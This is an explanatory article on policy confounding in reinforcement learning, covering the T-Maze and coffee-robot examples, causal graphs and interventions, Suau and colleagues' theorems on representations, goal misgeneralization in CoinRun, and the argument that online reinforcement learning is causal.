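# Policy confounding in reinforcement learning agents that learn from their own behavior

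## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its own behavior?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent's own actions produce the experience it learns from, and this can cause it to learn the wrong behavior. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary office robot that has learned to fetch coffee from the coffee machine and make copies in the printer room. The robot can reach the coffee machine by a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, so it normally takes the corridor when someone orders coffee. When an obstacle blocks the corridor during a coffee order, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper instead of coffee.

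Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the diagnosis: after many repetitions the robot has come to associate the printer room with the need to make copies. Nothing about the task was new that day. The longer route had always been open, and the robot had fetched coffee many times. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek contrast this with a robot that meets a wet floor for the first time, or that receives an order for a glass of water when it has never fetched one. Those are failures on unfamiliar problems. The coffee robot fails on a familiar problem because it arrives by an unusual path. Acting well on such paths, which the training environment allows but the trained agent does not normally take, is what they call out-of-trajectory generalization. (The obstacle is a change to the building, as they admit, but its only role in the story is to push the robot onto the other route.)

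### The learning loop

An agent acts for a while, records its observations and rewards, updates its rule for choosing actions, and then acts again under the new rule. Most other machine learning has no such loop. Anzalone (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a survey for particle physicists, that supervised and unsupervised models learn from data whose distribution does not depend on the model's outputs. A photo classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog will still see the same photographs in its next round of training, whereas an agent whose new rule takes it to different places will collect different data.

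Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of how an agent's behavior shapes its training data. If the agent currently rates moving left as the best action, samples from the left-hand side of the screen will dominate its training. If it then comes to rate moving right as best, samples from the right-hand side will dominate instead. They warn that this feedback can trap the agent in a poor solution.

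To illustrate the loop with invented numbers, suppose half of all orders are for coffee and half are for copies, and the untrained robot chooses between the two coffee routes with equal probability. Out of 100 orders, it goes to the printer room for all 50 copy orders and about 25 of the coffee orders. In these early records, a robot in the printer room is on a copy errand two times out of three, so it has to check the order to do well. Once the robot learns that the corridor is quicker, it stops going through the printer room for coffee. Every new record from the printer room then belongs to a copy errand, even though the building and the mix of orders haven't changed.

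The *state* s is the agent's situation at one moment. Suau and colleagues work with *factored* states, in which each state is a list of values, one per observed variable. The robot's list might be (coffee, corridor, nothing), giving the order, its location and what it is carrying. If the current observations leave out something relevant, the list also includes past observations and actions. The agent doesn't have to use the whole list. Its *state representation* is the part that its decisions or predictions depend on.

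A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. Running the policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The *return* from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on,

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, and the value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected return.

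The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Each training update changes the agent's π factors but not the environment's initial probability p(s₀) or transition probabilities P. If π gives an action zero probability, every trajectory that needs that action disappears from the data, even if the environment would easily permit it. This is why the robot's records no longer include coffee errands through the printer room.

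### Why networks drop variables and tables do not

Missing records need not do any harm by themselves. It depends on how the agent stores what it has learned.

The simplest store is a lookup table with one entry per state. In the robot's table, "coffee order, printer room" and "copy order, printer room" are separate entries. When the robot stops passing through the printer room on coffee errands, the first entry keeps its value from early training. That value may be rough, but copy errands will not overwrite it, however many the robot runs.

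Tables are impractical when states are large. The Atari agents of Mnih and colleagues took in four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers per state, so almost no state would occur twice. Mnih and colleagues note that separate estimates for each situation do not generalize, so practitioners use a *function approximator*, usually a neural network. This is a formula with adjustable weights that computes a value or a choice of action from the variables in the state. All states share the same weights, so whatever the network learns in one state carries over to similar states. That is the reason to use one, but it also means that what the network learns from copy errands in the printer room affects what it computes on coffee errands there.

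Training adjusts the network's weights to do better on the data at hand. If every recent record from the printer room has "copies" as the order, reading the order cannot improve any prediction made in that room, so training does nothing to keep the network reading it. Suau and colleagues observe that a network can form a more compact representation simply by ignoring a variable. Some algorithms merge the entries of a table, but they normally run before the agent learns its policy, so the policy cannot distort the result.

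There is good evidence that networks tend not to keep using the order, even though doing so would do no harm. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined pairs of pictures together. In one class, each example combined a handwritten 0 with a photo of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 with a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, the simpler of the two, and swapping out the photo left their answers unchanged. Larger networks and networks with several standard forms of extra regularization did the same.

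*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains this preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the description of the data that the rule fails to predict. A learner adopts a more complex feature only if it shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first. The theory predicts that extra data will often lead the learner to abandon a simple shortcut, because the shortcut's errors accumulate. The robot's case looks worse because more records of its usual errands would add no such errors. The robot already needs its location to steer, and on those errands location alone perfectly predicts what to do in the printer room.

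Both of these results come from supervised learning, so applying them to agents requires a small extrapolation. Suau and colleagues, however, examined the network of an agent in a small maze. The network first learned to rely on a signal late in the agent's route, then stopped responding to it there as training continued.

Their experiments use two standard algorithms, which differ in how long they keep old data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from data the current policy has just collected. It runs the policy for a while, trains on the resulting batch several times, and then discards it. A "clipping" rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction (typically 20%) per round. Anzalone calls PPO the most widely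 used on-policy algorithm.

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues is *off-policy*, meaning it can also learn from data produced by other policies, including the agent's own earlier ones. The network estimates the value of every available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one. Each experience goes into a *replay buffer*, which held the latest million frames in the 2013 experiments, and training uses random samples from it. A coffee robot trained with DQN could therefore keep learning from its early exploration of the printer room until newer experiences replaced those in the buffer.

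### Correlation, confounding and intervention

The robot mistakes a correlation for a more reliable relationship. Two variables correlate when learning the value of one changes what you should expect of the other. This can happen without either affecting the other, when a third variable, which the theory of causation calls a *confounder*, influences both.

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are seriously ill. Of the ill, 80 see a doctor this week, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy people. Half of the ill will be in hospital next month, whether or not they saw a doctor, and none of the healthy will. Among the 170 people who saw a doctor, 40 end up in hospital, or about 24%. Among the 830 who didn't, 10 do, or about 1%. The visits have no effect on who ends up in hospital. They look dangerous only because ill people are more likely to see a doctor.

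A *causal graph* draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Here it is

visit ← illness → hospital.

No arrow leads from seeing a doctor to ending up in hospital, but a path still connects them through illness. A path that starts backwards along an arrow pointing into the doctor's visit is called a *back-door path*. It can make the visit and hospitalization correlated even though the visit doesn't affect hospitalization. Holding illness, the confounder, fixed blocks this path. Among people who are ill, half of those who saw a doctor end up in hospital, and so do half of those who didn't.

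The other way to close it is to intervene. The *do-operator*, written do(·), stands for setting a variable from outside. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define an intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally determines a variable while leaving all other mechanisms alone. In the graph, this erases the arrows into the variable. If a lottery decided who sees the doctor, illness would no longer affect who goes, and about 5% of people would end up in hospital whether or not they went. So P(hospital | visit) is 24%, while P(hospital | do(visit)) is 5%. An insurer predicting a claim from a visit on file needs the first number, while a person deciding whether to go needs the second. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, notes that confusing the two would have absurd results, with patients avoiding the doctor to reduce the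 chance that they are seriously ill and people tampering with barometers to prevent storms.

Confounding can even reverse the ranking of two treatments. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else, and where older patients recover less often under either treatment. When the free parameter in their model is 0.2, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for the first treatment and 25% for the second. If treatments were assigned regardless of age, the rates would be 40% and 20%. A learner that relied on the records would therefore choose the second treatment, even though the first is better.

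The robot's graph has the same shape as the doctor's:

location ← order → item to bring back.

Under the settled policy, P(copies wanted | printer room) is 1. If we instead move the robot to the printer room at a random moment, the chance that it is on a copy errand is only one half, so P(copies wanted | do(printer room)) is 0.5. This confounding is unusual because the robot's own policy creates the arrow from order to location, by sending the robot to different rooms for different orders, whereas illness sends people to the doctor whatever a statistician does with the records. Suau and colleagues call confounding that comes from an agent's own policy *policy confounding*.

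This is puzzling because acting is supposed to prevent confounding. Scientists run experiments to escape confounders, and a reinforcement learning agent also chooses its own actions instead of watching someone else's. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves list intervention as a typical activity in reinforcement learning. We therefore need to explain how an agent's own policy can mislead it, and whether acting for itself gives it any protection.

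## How can an agent's policy create a false correlation?

The coffee robot's location predicts its errand only because its policy sends it to different rooms for different orders. Suau and colleagues study the same effect in a maze small enough to analyze completely, and they develop a general theory of it. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024, where it won an award for work on the scientific understanding of the field.

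### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent starts at the left-hand end of the maze, where it sees a signal that is either green or purple. A green goal and a purple goal are at the far right. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other one. It also receives −0.1 for each step, so it does best by taking a shortest route. After it leaves the start, the agent observes only its own location, although it can remember what it saw earlier.

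While the agent is still wandering, it has to remember the signal until it reaches the goals. But suppose it settles into a routine where it immediately moves up after a green signal and follows an upper route to the green goal, and moves down after a purple signal and follows a lower route to the purple goal. Now the agent is on the upper route only when the signal was green, so it can forget the signal after the first move and head for the goal at the end of its route.

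Suau and colleagues draw two causal graphs of the maze, one for an agent that acts at random and one for an agent that follows the optimal policy. With random actions, the part that matters is

signal → reward ← location ← actions.

No arrow runs from the signal to the actions, so an agent that is at the green goal after eight steps got there by chance, and the signal could have been either color. The reward there is +1 if the signal was green and −1 if it was purple, so you need to know both the signal and the location to predict it.

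The optimal policy adds an arrow from the signal to the first move. Every later location depends on that move, which gives

location ← first move ← signal → reward.

The arrow from location to reward remains, but a back-door path through the signal now also connects them. An agent at the green goal after eight steps must have seen a green signal, so its location is enough to predict a reward of +1.

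This only works if the two routes have no cells in common. Suau and colleagues mention in a footnote that the maze has other shortest routes. An agent could use the same cells for both signals and split off only near the goals, but it would then have to remember the signal until the split. Both routines earn the same reward, so whether the agent learns one that lets it forget the signal is partly luck.

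### How strong is the correlation?

A simplified example, a maze with two rows and no step costs, illustrates how the correlation grows as the policy converges. The agent sees a green or purple signal with equal probability. It takes the upper row with probability q after green and 1 − q after purple, then stays in its row until the end, where it can choose either goal.

Half of all episodes go through the upper row:

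P(upper) = ½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½.

The chance that the signal was green, given that the agent is in the upper row, is therefore

P(green | upper) = (½ · q) / ½ = q.

If the agent chooses the green goal from there, it earns +1 with probability q and −1 with probability 1 − q. On average that is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If someone places the agent in the upper row without looking at the signal, the chance that the signal is green is ½, and the green goal is worth 0 on average.

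For an untrained agent with q = 0.5, both averages are 0, so the row carries no information. In the same maze, they are 0.8 and 0 at q = 0.9, and 1 and 0 at q = 1.

An agent that remembers the signal earns 1 every time. An agent that goes by its row, choosing green in the upper row and purple in the lower one, earns 2q − 1 on average. The difference is 2(1 − q), which is 1 at q = 0.5, 0.2 at q = 0.9 and 0 at q = 1. So the more reliably the agent reaches the right row, the less it gains from remembering the signal. Random actions keep q below 1 and so preserve some of this gain.

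An agent that relies on location therefore isn't making a mistake on its own routes, because no policy in the maze earns more. Relying on location becomes a problem when something moves the agent to a different route. Suau and colleagues tested this by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent on the upper route slide down to the lower one and an agent on the lower route slide up. This is a harsher test than putting the agent in a random row. If q = 1 and the ice swaps the rows, every agent that ends up in the upper row has seen a purple signal. An agent that goes by its row will then choose the wrong goal every time and earn −1 on average, whereas random placement would give it 0. In the experiments, agents trained with PPO did much worse on the ice.

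### Location as a form of memory

The shortcut is harmless on the usual routes, and Suau and colleagues note that dropping redundant variables can also help when memory, computing power or data are limited. They compare it to human habits. You can drive to work while thinking about something else, but you may also drive there by mistake on a Sunday when you meant to buy groceries.

The idea that an agent can store information outside itself is older. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes a cart that has to travel back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point. Between the two, its observations don't show which way it should go, so the cart is given a memory bit that it can set through its actions and read along with its observations. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, then drives right while the bit is set and it hasn't reached the loading point. A policy with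 no memory of its own can follow this rule. The T-Maze has no memory bit, but the agent's first move records the signal in its position, so the agent can recover the signal from each later observation of its location.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, make the saving precise. They define an *artifact* as an observation that can occur only if some other particular observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page to mark her place. A folded corner reveals that she previously saw the page unfolded. They then prove that if a history H of m observations contains an artifact, there is a shorter history H′ of m − 1 observations with

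I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, so the shorter history predicts the next observation just as well. The experiments suggest that learning agents benefit. In a 13-by-13 grid, some agents could see the shortest path on the ground, though nobody had designed them to use it as memory. A simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward with the path visible than an agent with 64 weights per action earned without it.

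Under the settled policy in the T-Maze, being on the upper route is an artifact of the green signal, meaning that the agent's position serves as a record of the signal it saw. Unlike a path marked on the ground in advance, which stays in place when the agent wanders off it, the link between the upper route and the green signal holds only while the agent keeps to its routine. A detour therefore leaves the agent with a false record of the signal and no accurate record to check it against.

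### What does a representation have to keep?

To define when a representation Φ keeps enough information, let Φ(s) be the values of the variables it keeps from a state s. All states that share these values with s form a class, [s]. For example, if Φ keeps only the current location, all histories that end in the same cell belong to one class, whatever the signal was.

A *Markov representation* satisfies two equations for every state s, action a and next state s′:

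R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Σ P(s″ | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a), where the sum runs over all s″ in [s′].

The reward equation requires all states in a class to give the same reward for the same action, and the transition equation requires them to give the same probabilities for the next value of Φ. An agent that uses Φ can therefore expect the same return as one that uses the full state, from any starting point and under any policy.

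A *minimal representation* is a Markov representation in which removing any variable would break one of these equations. In the T-Maze, it consists of the signal and the current location. Adding the latest action keeps the representation Markov but makes it non-minimal. The signal and the starting cell do not form a Markov representation, because they do not determine the agent's current location.

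These standards are demanding for an agent that will visit only a few states. A *π-Markov representation* has to satisfy the same two equations only in the states that policy π visits, and only for actions to which π gives a positive probability. It is a *π-minimal representation* if removing any variable would break this weaker requirement. Under the optimal policy in the T-Maze, the location alone is π-minimal once the agent has left the start, where it still needs the signal to decide whether to go up or down.

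Suau and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that, for any policy π and any minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no variables beyond those in the minimal one, and sometimes needs fewer. The minimal representation's variables are always enough because equations that hold in every state also hold in the states that π visits. Fewer may be enough when π never takes an action that is the only way into certain states, because the equations no longer have to hold in those states. In the extreme case, π keeps the agent at the start forever, and the representation can be empty because the agent needs no information to predict that nothing will change.

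The proof uses a lemma that also applies to training. If a new policy uses only actions that the old policy also used, it visits no new states and so never needs more variables than before. An agent that gradually gives up actions can therefore rely on less and less information. But the proposition doesn't account for how often a policy takes each action. A policy that still takes every action occasionally can reach every state, so location alone is not π-Markov in the maze even if q is 0.999. In that case, the loss in return of 2(1 − q), only 0.002 per episode, is a better guide to what a network will do.

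### Why a smaller representation must fail somewhere

Proposition 1 might seem harmless. Suau and colleagues point out that you could take the missing variables for a coincidence of visiting only a few states, or expect a policy that allows such savings to be a poor one. The T-Maze rules out both, since the optimal policy is what makes the signal redundant. Their Definition 9 describes what has gone wrong. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

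R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

The left-hand side is what the retained variables predict along the policy's own trajectories, and the right-hand side is what follows when someone sets those variables from outside. At the green goal in the T-Maze, the left-hand side of the first line is +1, but the right-hand side is ±1 because an agent placed there may have seen either signal.

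Theorem 1 connects this definition to the savings. If a π-Markov representation keeps only some of the variables in a minimal representation, then π confounds it. Suau and colleagues prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the representation leaves out some of those variables and that π does not confound it.
2. Then its predictions are the same whether the agent reaches the retained values by following π or someone sets them from outside.
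3. Setting them from outside can produce any state in the class, including states that π never visits. The predictions must therefore be right in all of them.
4. This is exactly what the two Markov equations require, so the representation is Markov.
5. But it has fewer variables than a minimal representation, and by definition removing variables from a minimal representation leaves something that is not Markov. The supposition was therefore false.

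A representation that leaves out something essential must make a wrong prediction somewhere. If its predictions are all correct in the situations the agent encounters under its policy, the error must occur outside them.

The theorem establishes which representations would suffice, but not that a network will learn the smaller one. An agent that kept remembering the signal would do equally well on its usual routes. Any reason to expect the smaller one has to come from experiments on networks, such as those in which Shah and colleagues found that image classifiers tend to rely on simple features. Requiring the larger one directly would be hard. Suau and colleagues note that computing a Markov representation is usually intractable, so standard methods learn whatever earns a high return on the trajectories they train on.

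An agent's own next update can also invalidate its representation, without outside interference. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to this case. From a first state, the agent usually reaches state s₂, but with a small probability ε it reaches s₃. It nearly always takes action a₁ in both, so the two states have almost the same value and its network can treat them as one with hardly any loss. Very occasionally the agent tries action a₂, which earns +2 in s₂ but −2/ε in s₃. Because it also seldom reaches s₃, it almost never experiences that penalty.

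Suppose the agent now concludes that a₂ is the better action and takes it in both states. If ε is 0.1, the penalty is −20 and the agent's average reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) = −0.2. Taking a₂ only in s₂ would have worked well, but the agent's representation merged the two states. Delgrange and colleagues call this a *confounding policy update*. Merging the states was a reasonable simplification under the old policy, but it became harmful when the policy changed.

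### When a useless clock becomes sufficient

Policy confounding can lead an agent to use a variable that it should ignore, as well as to drop one that it needs, as in the T-Maze. In "Watch the Time", another of Suau and colleagues' examples, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal that gives a reward of +1 while avoiding pink cells that each give a reward of −0.1. It can see its location and a clock that counts the steps so far.

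If the agent moves at random, the clock is useless, because the reward depends on the agent's location and after ten steps it could be in many different cells. Suau and colleagues call a variable like the clock *superfluous*, meaning that it belongs to no minimal representation. But if the agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, it will always be in the same cell after ten steps. It can then infer its location from the clock, and its policy could be just a timetable: right at step 1, right at step 2, up at step 3.

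This is the idea behind Proposition 2, that a π-minimal representation can contain superfluous variables. In this grid, the clock alone is one π-minimal representation and the location alone is another. The proposition doesn't determine which of them a network will learn. The choice affects the agent's behavior only if something delays it. After losing one step, an agent that follows the clock will make its next turn one cell too early and may walk onto the pink cells, even though it can observe its location.

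Definition 9 covers this case, but Theorem 1 doesn't, because the clock is not a subset of the location. On the agent's usual route, a clock reading of 10 corresponds to one particular cell and reward, but if someone sets the clock to 10, the agent could be anywhere.

### Is the policy really the confounder?

Suau and colleagues write that policies act as confounders, and their general diagram has arrows from the policy to both the present and the future observations. This can't be literally true for an agent with a settled policy. A confounder makes two variables correlate by varying, as illness varies from patient to patient. A single fixed policy is the same in every recorded episode, so it can't explain differences between episodes.

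The signal does vary, and it is the common cause of the agent's location and the reward at each goal. The policy creates the causal link from the signal to the location. In "Watch the Time", the common cause is the number of elapsed steps, which determines the clock's display and, because the route is fixed, the agent's location.

If the agent still takes the signal into account, it holds the common cause fixed, which closes the back-door path. Confounding therefore needs both a policy that ties location to the signal and a representation that omits the signal, so one could prevent it by changing either where the agent goes or what it keeps track of.

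The policy can be a confounder in the literal sense if the training data come from several policies. For example, a replay buffer might contain records from an early, clumsy policy that favored the upper row and a later, skillful one that favored the lower row. Average returns would be higher in the lower row even though the choice of row did not affect them, because the policy affects both the row and how well the agent acts afterwards.

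### What does it mean to set a representation from outside?

The do-operator in Definition 9 also differs from the usual one. An ordinary intervention that puts the agent in the upper row leaves half of all signals green, so the green goal yields +1 half the time and −1 the other half.

Suau and colleagues instead let do(Φ(s)) cover every state in the class [s] without assigning the states weights, so they write the reward at the green goal as ±1. *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Suau's 2024 doctoral thesis, contains the same theory and makes this explicit by writing the reward under a representation as a set of values.

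*Breaking Habits*, the later paper, does use weights, but for a different purpose. To define the value of a representation, Suau averages over the states in its class in proportion to how often the policy visits them:

P^π(s′ | Φ(s)) = d^π(s′) / Σ d^π(s″), where the sum runs over all s″ in [s]

and d^π is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in a state. In the upper row of the simplified maze, the weights are q for green and 1 − q for purple, which gives the 2q − 1 from before. This is the average that the agent would learn from its own data, and so the quantity to compare with an intervention.

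The choice of weights affects which cases count as confounding. The comparisons below are for an agent that chooses the green goal from the upper row.

| q | Average reward on its own trajectories | Average reward if placed there | Rewards that occur on its own trajectories | Rewards that can occur if placed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
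| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 only | +1 and −1 |

The averages differ at q = 0.9, when the agent's row has become a fairly good but misleading guide to the right goal. The sets of possible rewards differ only at q = 1. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a stricter criterion than either comparison. Under it, a representation avoids confounding only if its predictions hold in every state of the class. Location alone fails that test even at q = 0.5, where the policy has created no correlation. Suau accepts this consequence in *Breaking Habits*, where only Markov representations strictly pass.

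By Theorem 1, the policy of the agent that never leaves the start confounds its empty representation, even though the agent doesn't suffer from a false correlation. An ordinary intervention on an empty list of variables sets nothing, so it cannot change any prediction. The agent just has no experience of the rest of the maze.

Every version agrees at q = 1, so the T-Maze example still holds. The comparison of averages is more useful for following an agent through training, though, because it is zero when the policy ignores the signal and grows as the two become linked. The paper's definition also covers representations that simply contain too little information and agents that have seen too little.

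### Correlations that designers plant

Agents can also learn misleading correlations that their own policies did not create. The best-known examples are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still made their way skillfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze likewise kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. The researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for failures in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

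An agent on the ice that heads straight for the purple goal after a green signal looks much like the agent in CoinRun, but the correlation it learned has a different source. Changing the policy while keeping the training environment fixed shows where each correlation came from. If the agent in the T-Maze starts moving at random, its location stops predicting the signal, whereas the coin in CoinRun is at the right-hand end however the agent moves. The designers of the CoinRun levels built the correlation into the environment's factors in the trajectory probability, p(s₀) and P, while the agent in the T-Maze creates it through π.

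The remedies differ accordingly. An agent could explore the original CoinRun levels forever without finding a coin in the middle, so someone has to change the levels. A small change may be enough. Langosco and colleagues got far better results by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The T-Maze needs no such change because it already contains both signals and both routes, and an agent can still walk from one route to the other, though it has stopped doing so.

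*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces goal misgeneralization to training in which situations that separate the real goal from a stand-in are rare, so a policy with the wrong goal is still close to optimal. It proposes training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The same diagnosis fits the T-Maze, where the rare situation is an agent on the upper route after a purple signal. But in CoinRun the designers decide how rare these situations are, while in the T-Maze they become rarer as the agent improves.

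### Is the ice a change of rules?

Out-of-trajectory generalization is a special case of *out-of-distribution generalization*, which also covers settings with new rewards, new observations or new rules of movement. Suau and colleagues count the ice as an out-of-trajectory case, although it seems to be a new rule of movement. They argue that the ice, like the blocked corridor, only forces a detour that was possible in the original maze. Sliding from the upper route to the lower one has the same effect as moving down twice.

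Whether this defense works depends on what a better agent could have done. An agent that remembers the signal and knows its location can still choose the right goal after sliding across the ice, though it takes a few extra steps. It could have learned everything it needed in the original maze. If the designers had instead changed the rewards so that a green signal called for the purple goal, the same agent would go to the wrong goal despite its perfect memory, and it could not have learned to avoid this mistake in the original maze.

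## Is self-generated data evidence from interventions?

An agent in the T-Maze runs its own experiments, since it chooses its moves and observes the rewards. Schulte and Poupart (2024) conclude in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that such an agent can predict the effects of its actions without a causal model, because the ordinary conditional probabilities it estimates from its own experience already give the right answer. This result is compatible with policy confounding, despite the apparent conflict, because the two results concern different interventions.

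### Why acting for yourself helps

A reward comes after the action that precedes it, so it cannot have caused that action. Any misleading correlation between the two must therefore come from a confounder, and only a hidden one is dangerous. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience has no hidden ones to worry about:

1. In online learning, the agent that collects the data also learns from it.
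2. The policy that chose the recorded actions and the policy that the agent is now learning therefore have the same observations to work with. Schulte and Poupart call this *observation-equivalence*.
3. The learner therefore observes every cause of the recorded actions that could also affect their outcomes. This is *action sufficiency*.
4. It follows that P(outcome | o, a) = P(outcome | o, do(a)) for any observations o and action a.

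The observations include remembered ones. The random numbers an agent uses to explore also affect its actions. The agent may not record them, but they don't confound the data because they influence nothing else.

The last step rests on a lemma. If you condition on all the direct causes of an action, seeing the action and setting it lead to the same predictions. A single decision is enough to show why. Let y be the outcome and z everything relevant that the agent can't observe. If the policy chooses from o alone, the joint probability is

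P(o, z, a, y) = P(o, z) · π(a | o) · P(y | o, z, a).

Setting the action from outside removes the factor π(a | o) and leaves the others alone. Looking only at records with observations o and action a removes it too, because it is the same number for every z and cancels when we divide by the total. Either way, the result is

P(y | o, a) = P(y | o, do(a)) = Σ P(z | o) · P(y | o, z, a), where the sum runs over all z.

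If the policy had also used z, the factor would be π(a | o, z), which can vary with z. It would therefore not cancel, and you could learn something about z from seeing the action. Schulte and Poupart extend the equality from single rewards to action values, which they build from the rewards and transitions at each step.

Their running example is a game like soccer or hockey. A player is healthy or injured, near the goal or far from it, and faces a healthy or an injured goalkeeper, each with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and near the goal, and the shot goes in only if the goalkeeper is injured.

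The player knows her own health. When she is healthy and near the goal, half her shots go in. If someone made her shoot in that situation, her chance of scoring would still be 1/2, because the only thing she doesn't know is the state of the goalkeeper.

A coach can see where players stand but not whether they are healthy. Only healthy players took the recorded shots from near the goal, and half of those shots went in. If the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, the player scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured. Each has a 1/2 chance, so the chance of scoring is 1/4, lower than the 1/2 the coach might expect from the records.

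Schulte and Poupart's conclusion also covers an agent that sometimes acts at random or trains from a replay buffer, because its earlier policies had access to the same observations. It can even cover other people's data if nothing is hidden. For example, the Go program AlphaGo began its training on games between human masters, and the whole board was visible to both the masters and the program.

### Can you tell from the data?

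Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, reach a similar result for agents that remember their past. They define an *interventional regime*, in which whoever collected the data chose each action using only the history h_t, the observations and actions so far. In that regime,

p(o_{t+1} | o_0, …, o_t, do(a_0, …, a_t)) = p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

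An agent needs the left-hand side for planning and can estimate the right-hand side by counting. Observations here include rewards. The data can come from any policy that has some chance of taking every action after every history.

An online agent's data belong to this regime by construction. Data from people may too. Gasse and colleagues, for example, find it hard to imagine a human playing an Atari game with any information beyond picture and sound.

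A door with two buttons and a light illustrates the case where an agent learns from its own actions. The light is red 60% of the time and green 40% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colorblind person who tries the buttons herself will learn that A works 60% of the time and B works 40% of the time, so she should press A.

Suppose she instead watches someone who can see the color and always presses the right button. Every press of either button opens the door, so both look perfect and she has no reason to prefer A. If the other person called out the color before each press, she could estimate how well each button works for each color and average over the colors, although the other person would also have to press the wrong button now and then.

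You can't tell from records alone whether they come from observation or intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues show this for the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward. Data can have this Markov property whether the agent merely watched the behavior or produced it, so the property doesn't guarantee that the data are safe to learn from.

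Their example has two states and two actions. In the observational data, both actions appear to have a value of 9 in either state. If the agent sets the actions itself, the action that matches the state has a value of 8.2 and the other 7.56. The observational data therefore overstate both values and don't show that the matching action is better.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment of this type, there is another that produces the same observed transition probabilities and average rewards but responds differently to interventions. To tell the two environments apart, you need to know how the recorded actions were chosen. The designers of an online agent know this, which is the strength of Schulte and Poupart's argument.

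### An intervention on the action, not the location

The equality in their argument concerns the agent's next action. It gives the expected outcome if an agent in the upper row of the maze now picks the green goal, given everything that influenced the choice. It does not imply that the agent reached the upper row independently of the signal, and policy confounding concerns this dependence between the agent's row and the signal. In Suau and colleagues' definition, the do-operator applies to the state features that the agent uses, while the action is an ordinary condition.

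The agent chose its moves in response to the signal, so its location depended on the signal even though it set that location itself. Bareinboim and colleagues recount how a similar problem led the statistician Ronald Fisher to propose randomized experiments. Farmers tended to use pesticides on their best land, so the pesticides seemed more effective than they were. Although the farmers chose which land to treat, their records could still mislead someone who ignored the quality of the soil. Fisher's solution was to assign the treatment to plots at random.

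An agent that acts at random runs a randomized experiment like Fisher's. If it follows a policy instead, it runs a separate experiment for each history it might have seen, and comparing actions within each history is fair. But if it then pools results from different histories, it can confuse the effects of its actions with the effects of those histories, just as pooling crop yields from good and bad land can confuse the effects of a treatment with those of the soil.

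Schulte and Poupart's lemma allows some pooling of data, because the learner has to condition on the causes of the action but not on everything else it observes. In their example, a driver deciding whether to brake needs to know about the car in front and its tail light but can ignore her own brake light.

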